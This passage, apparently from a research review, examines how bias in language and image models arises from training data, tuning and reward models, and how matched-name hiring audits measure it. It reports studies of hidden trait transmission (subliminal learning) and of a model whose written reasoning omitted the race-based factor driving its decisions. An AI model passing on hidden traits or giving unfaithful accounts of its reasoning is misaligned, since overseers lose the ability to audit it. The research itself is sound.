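Here $p(u,v)$ is the probability that both words occur in a passage. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the value for the unstereotyped word from the value for the stereotyped one. If "Italy" appears in 2% of the passages that contain "lazy" and 1% of those that contain "diligent", the difference is $\log 2$. An untrained model's preferences showed no relation to these differences. A positive relation appeared by step 2,000 of training and persisted. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

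General language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that models acquire both this ability and stereotypes by learning which words tend to occur together. If so, it would be hard to teach a model fluent English without also teaching it the stereotypes in the text. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is a correlation, and testing the explanation requires changing the training text.

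### Changing the text and repeating the training

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. When the developers left out Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Leaving out FLAN, a collection of worked tasks, lowered the overall score on CrowS-Pairs but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

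Developers also use quality filters, which score documents and keep the best ones. In one comparison, a filter kept the top 10% of documents from two collections of web text. The table shows how the bias scores changed, in percentage points. The last row is an estimate of how much two models would typically differ by chance.

| | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, after filtering | +3.70 | +2.00 |
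| DCLM-Baseline, after filtering | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| Chance difference between two training runs (one standard deviation) | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The estimate comes from another experiment by Yahia and colleagues, on ten models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the order of the data. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. Those ten models were smaller and learned from different text, so the last row is only a rough guide. Still, only one of the four changes is more than twice the chance difference. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a filter's effect depends on the collection, but the evidence is thin because the comparison had only one training run per recipe.

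Chance affects scores for particular kinds of stereotype even more. Across the ten seeds, scores for physical appearance varied by 19 points, compared with 4 points for the overall score. Removing any one source from Dolma raised the physical-appearance score, but chance could explain this pattern because every comparison used the same unaltered model. If that model happened to score low, all of the altered ones would look worse.

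Mixing two collections, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, produced no clear trend either. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the StereoSet score was 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. Even with a single recipe, the scores from five runs would typically span about 2 points.

Rebalancing the training text can shift a model's biases, but researchers can't yet predict how. It may improve one score while making another worse, and testing each data mix takes several expensive training runs. Filters can also remove one group's writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that a blocklist used to clean C4, a widely used web corpus, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a paper on a German quality filter, acknowledges that filtering for educational content doesn't guarantee an unbiased model and calls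 for audits of its effect.

### Tuning with examples and preferences

After pretraining, developers tune a language model to answer questions. They usually start with supervised tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Then they use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one. Both stages use much less data than pretraining, so trying to reduce bias there takes fewer resources.

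In the study by Thaler and colleagues, supervised tuning brought OLMo 7B closer to an even split between men and women, from an average of 35 points away to 21. Preference training then moved it to 25 points away, but now the model overrepresented women in most occupations. The example conversations were 61% male, so copying them wouldn't produce a female majority. The preference data may explain part of the shift, because the rejected answers were more male-dominated than the accepted ones. Training a model to avoid the rejected answers would push it towards writing about women. Some of the change may also come from the prompts, since the untuned model completed sentences and the tuned ones answered questions.

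Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through each stage of tuning. Their prompts asked for short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating anyone's sex, and another model judged whether the main character was a man or a woman. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the untuned model's odds after supervised tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the model already wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce, so tuning widened the gap.

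The text used for supervised tuning doesn't explain this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Counting words in the data predicted the associations of Girrbach's image models fairly well, but here it would have predicted a shift in the opposite direction.

Although women became more common, the stereotypes remained. The odds of a female character were 8 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter. This is easier to understand from the mathematics of preference training. Developers often train a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. They then tune the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit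 Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward score, $\beta$ sets how much the reward matters, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probability of a story about a woman by that of a story about a man cancels $Z_x$ and leaves

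$$\text{tuned odds} = \text{base odds}\times e^{\beta(r_{\text{woman}}-r_{\text{man}})}$$

If the reward model scores the two stories equally, tuning doesn't change the odds. If it scores women higher by the same amount in every occupation, all the odds rise by the same factor. A factor of 3.14 would raise a 1% chance of a female character to 3%, a 50% chance to 76%, and a 90% chance to 97%. Women would appear more often in every job, but nearly all the carpenters would still be men. This can explain only part of the increase in OLMo 3, because most of it came from supervised tuning, which the formula doesn't describe.

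When the prompt stated the character's sex, tuning also made OLMo 3's stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised tuning and was not statistically significant after the later stages.

Yahia and colleagues found much smaller effects of tuning when they compared the probabilities of stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. Tuning raised the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and lowered it by 9% in Llama 3.2. To see whether tuning had changed how the models processed these sentences, the researchers scrambled the word naming the group, which weakened the preference. They then restored one part of the model's internal activity from an unscrambled run and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity from a tuned model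 restored about as much of the preference in the untuned model as the untuned model's own activity did, and the same was true when they put the untuned model's activity into the tuned model.

They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but they found no reliable way to do that in their own experiments with training text. The OLMo 3 results also show that tuning can greatly change whom a model writes about. These findings are compatible if tuning changes the overall share of women in a model's writing but leaves the learned associations mostly in place.

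*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models prefer text that goes against stereotypes about race and religion, but prefer stereotyped text about gender and professions. The two tendencies can average out to nearly zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the model was neutral.

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it started as. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, but started one from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. In an earlier comparison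 of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data, the top answers were variations of "freedom" for the Llama-based model and "love" for the Gemma-based one.

With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from another developer still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, which may be because that developer used a method designed to preserve more of the original model. These differences are in values rather than in how a model treats groups of people, but they show how persistent a base model's preferences can be.

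### Several models trained on the same people

These experiments examine one model at a time. To find out whether shared data make separate models fail the same people, researchers have to train several models and vary how much the models share. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues did this to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with components in common produce more systemic failures.

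The experiment used three datasets: 1,000 German credit contracts, US census records on 3.6 million people, and records of law students. One model trained on the German data predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the amount borrowed was over 2,000. Three models trained on the census data predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A person counted as a systemic failure if every model was wrong about them. Because the models predicted different things, the experiment is more like several institutions asking different questions about the same person than like rival banks deciding on the same loan.

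In the shared condition, the researchers drew $n$ people at random and trained every model on them. In the separate condition, they drew a different $n$ people for each model. Both conditions used the same number of people per model from the same population, so only the overlap between the training sets differed. They repeated the comparison with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 training runs for each sample size.

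The error rates in the two conditions were almost identical. But across the three datasets and four types of model, models that had learned from the same people generally failed together more often, relative to the independence baseline.

The pattern did not hold at some sample sizes in the census data, where separate training sets produced at least as much joint failure as shared ones. Few people are failed by every model, so measured joint failure varies a lot from run to run. The difference between shared and separate training sets also shrank as the samples grew. Two large random samples from one population contain nearly the same information, so models trained on them make nearly the same mistakes.

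In the census data, the researchers measured joint failure for individuals and for nine racial groups. The ratio of observed to expected failures was higher for individuals, while for groups it was usually close to 1. Part of this difference arises because the group ratio multiplies each group's average error rates, which hides who within the group was affected. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the people in every racial group, and they fail exactly the same people. The ratio for individuals is 10, because both models fail 10% of people when independent errors would give 1%. The ratio for groups is 1, because every group has the same error rate. An audit that compares only racial groups could therefore miss that both models fail the same people.

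The experiment is good evidence that sharing data can cause shared failures, since nothing else differed between the conditions. It may understate the effect of sharing in practice, because even the models trained on separate data learned from the same population. If a bank in Munich and a bank in Hamburg each used their own customers' records, their training data would differ more.

### Several models built on the same base

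Bommasani, Creel and colleagues expected a shared base model to have a similar effect, but their results for images showed the opposite. They trained models on photographs of celebrities to detect whether a person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from random numbers and learned only from these photographs. Others used CLIP, either through probing, which keeps CLIP fixed and trains a simple classifier on its representations, or through fine-tuning, which starts from CLIP and retrains all of its numbers.

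Models trained from scratch had the most shared failures relative to the independence baseline, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. If sharing a base model causes shared failures, models trained from scratch should have had the fewest, because they have no base model in common. The researchers suggest that these models picked up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP was less affected because it had already learned from a much larger collection.

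That explanation fits the data-sharing result, because all of the models learned from the same celebrity photographs. But the experiment compared CLIP with no base model at all, so the systems differed both in whether they shared a base and in how much they had learned beforehand. A cleaner test would compare two systems built on CLIP with two systems built on different base models of similar quality. The result suggests that a good base model can reduce shared failures, but not that it is harmless for everyone to use the same one.

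A second experiment used RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews, news articles and other texts. All the systems were built on RoBERTa, and only the method of adapting it differed. The texts had no authors in common, so the researchers could measure joint failure only for groups, which they defined by gender. Probing again produced the most joint failure, as the hypothesis predicts. Full fine-tuning and a lighter method called BitFit produced about the same amount, although BitFit leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's numbers unchanged. The share of numbers that two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together. Even a small adjustment can reduce joint failure if it changes how the model represents its input, which probing can't do.

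Christian and colleagues came closer to the cleaner test with their reward models, because they varied the base and held the rest constant. The base made a lasting difference to the scores. In a related analysis of ten leading reward models, the choice of base accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how differently the models ranked words. The question of what the greatest thing ever is has no right answer, so these studies measure shared preferences rather than shared errors. A shared base could also affect image generators. According to *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), three reward models that developers use to tune them, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, all started from CLIP.

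### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model trained on an older model's output can copy the mistakes in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that it can also pick up the older model's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to favour an animal, such as owls. They give it lists of random numbers to continue and discard any answer that contains anything else. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before the training.

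Students can pick up harmful behaviour as well as favourite animals. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students of a teacher that behaved harmfully also produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. A company that checks generated training data for offensive content could therefore still pass on an unwanted trait.

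Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. A simplified calculation suggests why the starting point could matter. Suppose both models start from the same numbers, and training then changes the teacher's numbers by a small amount $d$. On any input, including a list of random numbers, the teacher's output changes by about $Jd$, where $J$ records how the output responds to a small change in each number. Now train the student for one small step to match the teacher's output, using squared error. Its numbers move by $s = \eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and

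$$d\cdot s = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's movement never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. A student that started from different parameters would have a different $J$, and its movement could point either way. The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also doesn't cover a teacher whose preference for owls comes from an instruction, because an instruction doesn't change the model's parameters. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is still unclear.

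Later work has found that the effect is fragile, at least in models whose numbers researchers can examine. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point to the way researchers had trained the students. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original table of numbers $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

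The rank $r$ is the width of the narrow tables, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In Qwen2.5, a love of cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and a love of eagles, owls or wolves did so at rank 64. A love of dolphins did not pass to the student at any rank. When the researchers trained all the model's numbers instead of using LoRA, no animal preference passed to the student.

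The effect also depended on the introductory instruction that tells the model what it is. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's usual introduction, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers if the test used the same introduction, but in 12.9% if the test used none. The researchers found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. They also report that Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the places in the number lists where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and that leaving those places out of the training eliminated it.

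Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence supports this for the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and it is less clear whether the conclusion applies to those models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

For shared errors, the most important limit on this effect is probably that it requires a common base model. If two vendors start from the same model and tune it on text from one teacher built on that model, both products could pick up the same hidden trait. Vendors with different base models are unlikely to share errors in this way, although both could still copy mistakes visible in the text. The traits passed on in these experiments were favourite animals and harmful behaviour, not prejudice against a group of people, and according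 to Nature Asia, the researchers consider most of them simplistic.

### From small models to the ones in use

The largest model that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and the data-sharing experiments used models small enough to run on a laptop. Companies deploy much larger systems, with training data and tuning that outsiders can't see. Whether a result applies to those systems depends partly on whether its cause weakens as models and datasets grow.

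Accidents of sampling matter less in larger samples, which is why the effect of sharing data shrank as samples grew in the experiments of Bommasani, Creel and colleagues. For models trained on most of the public web, it may make little difference whether two developers use the same copy or collect their own. Their models could still share many errors, because both copies have the same gaps and stereotypes.

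Biases that come from the source don't necessarily shrink as models or datasets grow. Christian and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned more towards "freedom" and Gemma more towards "love", and the difference generally grew with model size. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on 2 billion captioned pictures were more biased than models trained on the 400 million in LAION-400M.

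A small experiment can therefore show that a cause is real, and sometimes whether its effect is likely to grow or shrink, but it can't show how large the effect is in a commercial product. Even the direction may be unreliable, since adding a large base model in the celebrity-photograph experiment reversed the result the researchers expected. Measuring the effect in a deployed model would take at least two full-scale training runs that differed in only one factor, and preferably several runs of each version, because the bias scores varied so much between random seeds.

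## Tests that change only the person's apparent group

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can run matched-input tests on it, for example by sending it the same résumé under two different names. These tests don't require access to the training data, so they work even when a developer publishes very little about its product.

### Running a test

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a résumé and a video interview transcript. They removed details that could reveal race or sex, such as names, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by adding a name, a title and pronouns. Each group had twenty names, chosen from voter records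 because they are strongly associated with that group.

Next, the researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, to check that they could detect the cue. In most cases over 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, a finding of no difference could mean that the model had failed to detect the cue. Each model then rated every version from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings across groups. The same steps work for a loan file or a patient's notes, and the cue can be a dialect or a stated group instead of a name.

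In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their test on the study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to US employers. They made 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs, with a distinctively white name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other. The model saw one profile at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2023, made the same decision for both candidates in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443.

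Score each pair 1 if only the white-named candidate advances, −1 if only the Black-named one does, and 0 otherwise. The average gap is

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212$$

or 2.12 percentage points. The squared score is 1 in the 1,396 pairs with different answers and 0 elsewhere, so the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}396/24{,}024 - 0.0212^2}{24{,}024}} = 0.00155$$

The 95% confidence interval is 1.82 to 2.43 points (1.96 standard errors in each direction). Each job supplied four pairs, which are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole jobs and got the same interval.

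Matching the résumés makes the estimate much more precise. If the two sets of names had been on unrelated résumés and half of the candidates had advanced, the standard error would have been 0.46 points, three times as large. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs, but its overall gap was 3 points in favour of Black names.

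### Early tests of names and dialects

Some résumé-screening systems use an embedding model to convert each résumé and the job description into lists of numbers, then pick the résumés closest to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models with 120 names, controlling for how common each name is. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, report that the models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men.

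Part of such a gap may come from general instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval models' results can change about as much after edits unrelated to demographics as after changes of race or gender. A good test therefore also includes an irrelevant edit, to measure how much the answers change when the person's apparent group stays the same.

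Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the opposite direction. The eight models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. When they repeated the test on GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they reworded the prompt and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

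In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. They never mentioned race or used a name. In one version of the test, each pair of tweets had the same meaning. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of these speakers, compared with 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

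Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't adequately explain these gaps. They then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favourably when asked about them directly, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so current models may behave differently.

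### Scores, interviews and salaries

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned qualifications and names at random instead of pairing identical résumés, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

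These differences are small, but they can change decisions when there is a cut-off. About 35% of applicants scored at least 80. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than white men to reach that score, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. If the four groups were equally large, the impact ratio for Black men would be about 0.91, well above the benchmark of 0.8. A test can therefore detect an effect of race that the usual check for adverse impact would not flag.

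All five models tested in the version that An and colleagues published in 2025 gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men, according to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

Gao and colleagues tested 13 newer models, released between 2024 and April 2026. Nine favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 had favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve newer models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

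Keita and colleagues found that salary estimates favoured men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They then asked five older models to estimate salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions.

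The names were only part of the cause. Women's résumés also contained words such as "empathetic", and men's contained words such as "decisive". A follow-up test on 300 résumés varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. When the Chinese model DeepSeek acted as the recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.47% and male-coded wording raised it by 1.03%, which add up to the full gap of 2.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the wording also added 1.03%, but the name, title and pronouns made no clear difference.

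GPT-3.5 was in four of these studies, and the results for it don't agree:

| Study | GPT-3.5's task | Difference by sex | Difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teachers from 1 to 5 | Favours women | Favours minority applicants |
| An and colleagues | Score résumés from 0 to 100 | Favours women | Black men score below white men, Black women above them |
| Gao and colleagues | Offer a phone interview | Favours men | Favours white applicants |
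| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Favours men | Depends on the groups compared |

Studies of GPT-3.5 disagree about whether it is biased, probably not only because OpenAI released several versions of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two early studies of the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found none.

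### Instructions and internal edits

A simple remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the gaps almost disappeared. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

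Whenever there was a gap, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gap, but removing it made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who reads a model's explanations to check for bias could easily miss it.

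Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They averaged the activations for two groups, such as texts with white and Black names, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $u$, scaled to length 1. An activation $v$ has the value $v\cdot u$ along that direction. The edit replaces this value with $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

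$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 2, so the rest of the model can no longer use it to tell the groups apart. The researchers made this edit at every layer, for both race and gender.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Google's Gemma-3. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

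### When the model writes the résumé

A matched test usually keeps the work history fixed, but a model that writes résumés can generate a different history for each name. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write résumés and then evaluate them. It wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and male names, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less experience, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

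ChatGPT then rated the older men as better candidates. It may have done so without any further bias about names, because the first step had already given women weaker work histories. A test that only scored matched résumés would miss the combined effect.

Models also summarise résumés for recruiters. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* reports that changing race altered summaries more often than changing gender did. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines the facts in a summary separately from its evaluative wording and finds that names mainly affect the wording. The effects are consequential but rare, so small tests can miss them. If a name causes a serious change in one résumé out of 500, a test with 100 résumés has only an 18% chance of including such a case.

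### Tests of 2026 models

The newest models show smaller gaps. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons of demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (interval 0.002 to 0.092), but this difference was not significant after the correction.

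A finding of no difference is useful only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.1 from zero. With extra data on hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as 0.067 positions, the largest racial penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. They couldn't rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage.

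The order in which the candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their race. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

When four applications were identical except for the candidates' names, the models always ranked the candidates equally, as the instructions allowed. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked identical candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were suppressing a racial preference. To get a more informative ranking, the researchers used applications of different quality and rotated the names among them.

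### Why the findings point in different directions

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different tasks. A model can be more likely to recommend a woman than a man for an interview, yet suggest a lower salary for her. Ranking also differs from scoring, because two candidates with the same score may have to be placed in order. In the charitable-aid study that Vohra and Ravikiran tried to extend, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them in side-by-side rankings. Their own study found no such reversal, perhaps because it allowed ties.

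Individual names can also mislead. *Fragile preferences* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 trials, although the researchers had picked names to avoid racial and ethnic cues. Suppose preferences for individual names have a standard deviation of 2 points and a test uses $k$ names per group. Even without any racial bias, the gap between two groups would have a standard deviation of

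$$2\sqrt{2/k}$$

This error is 1.3 points with five names and 0.6 with twenty, and adding more résumés doesn't reduce it. The confidence interval calculated for GPT-3.5 above leaves it out because the calculation treats the choice of names as fixed.

The way researchers report a gap can also exaggerate it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them and found effects that varied with the model, the job and the group, some of them larger than two standard deviations. But if a model gives nearly every résumé in a group the same score, the standard deviation is tiny, and a gap of one point out of 100 can equal several standard deviations.

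Newer models may also differ because of safety training. Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 pushed models from favouring white names towards favouring Black names, and that later models moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was their only model from before 2024, and two other studies found that it favoured women. They also did not compare the same model with and without the training. Even if the explanation is right, good results on name tests may not extend to subtler cues. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have implicit biases.

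### Do different companies' models lean the same way?

Within a single study, models from different companies usually favour the same group. The models Gaebler tested came from three companies and all tended to favour women, as did the models An tested from four companies. The models Keita tested all gave men higher salaries, and every clear gap in the study by Karvonen and Marks favoured women and Black candidates. In the study by Gao and colleagues, all 13 newer models, which came from eight companies, favoured Black names on average, though some only slightly. If each model's direction were an independent coin toss, all 13 would agree about once in 4,096 tries.

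The direction of this apparent shared bias changes from study to study. Every model in a study gets the same résumés, names and instructions, so an odd feature of these materials could make all the models favor the same group. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a shared bias than the coin-toss calculation suggests. It would be more convincing if the same models favored the same group on several independently made sets of résumés.

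The VoxDev summary suggests two possible causes of the agreement: internet training text that overrepresents certain views and human feedback that overcorrects for some biases. Both fit the training experiments described earlier, in which tuning made one model write about women more often but left many stereotypes in place. Matched tests can't distinguish between these causes.

Two models with the same average bias against men may reject the same men or entirely different ones.

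### What the test leaves out

The insurer's first screener could pass a matched-name test perfectly even though it advanced 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If it never reads names, changing them has no effect. Real groups of applicants can differ in their schools, job histories and test scores, and a matched test removes those differences by design. Gaebler and colleagues therefore also calculated selection rates for the real teachers. With a cut-off of 5, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, but with a cut-off of 4 it selected white applicants more often. The estimates were imprecise and couldn't show whether the gaps came from bias or from differences in qualifications.

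Features other than names and pronouns can also reveal a person's group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the selection rates barely changed, and the models could still infer race and gender accurately. Karvonen and Marks left out names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in prestige as well as race, but an edit based only on explicit signals of race and gender, such as names, reduced this gap, so at least part of the gap probably came from race.

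Keita and colleagues note that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. If a model gives a lower score to a name common among poorer Black families, the cause could be race, class or both. Using only middle-class names would separate the two more cleanly but leave out people who face both kinds of prejudice. Models may also fail to identify the group that researchers intend. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group on résumés intended to represent white applicants, only 8% of the answers were "white", mostly because the models answered that the group was unclear.

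A matched test shows that two answers differ, but not which one is correct. If a model offers an interview under one name and refuses it under another, it may have overrated the first candidate or underrated the second. To find out which, testers need cases with known answers.

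## Tests that compare the wrong answers of many models

When every question has a known answer, researchers can give the same questions to many models and count how often their mistakes coincide. This often takes little work, because public leaderboards store the answers that hundreds of models gave to thousands of questions. It is harder to decide how much overlap to expect from models that have nothing in common, and the conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

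### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

An early comparison covered systems that companies were selling at the time. Toups and colleagues analysed three commercial systems each for recognising facial expressions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text, on eleven datasets in all. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than the independence baseline predicts. Four of the datasets show the size of the gap:

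| Dataset | Error rate of the best system | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (facial expressions) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| FER+ (facial expressions) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| SHOP (sentiment) | 7.8% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

The share of cases that all three systems got wrong was often about half the share that the best system got wrong. So when the best system got a case wrong, trying both competitors would have produced a right answer only about half the time.

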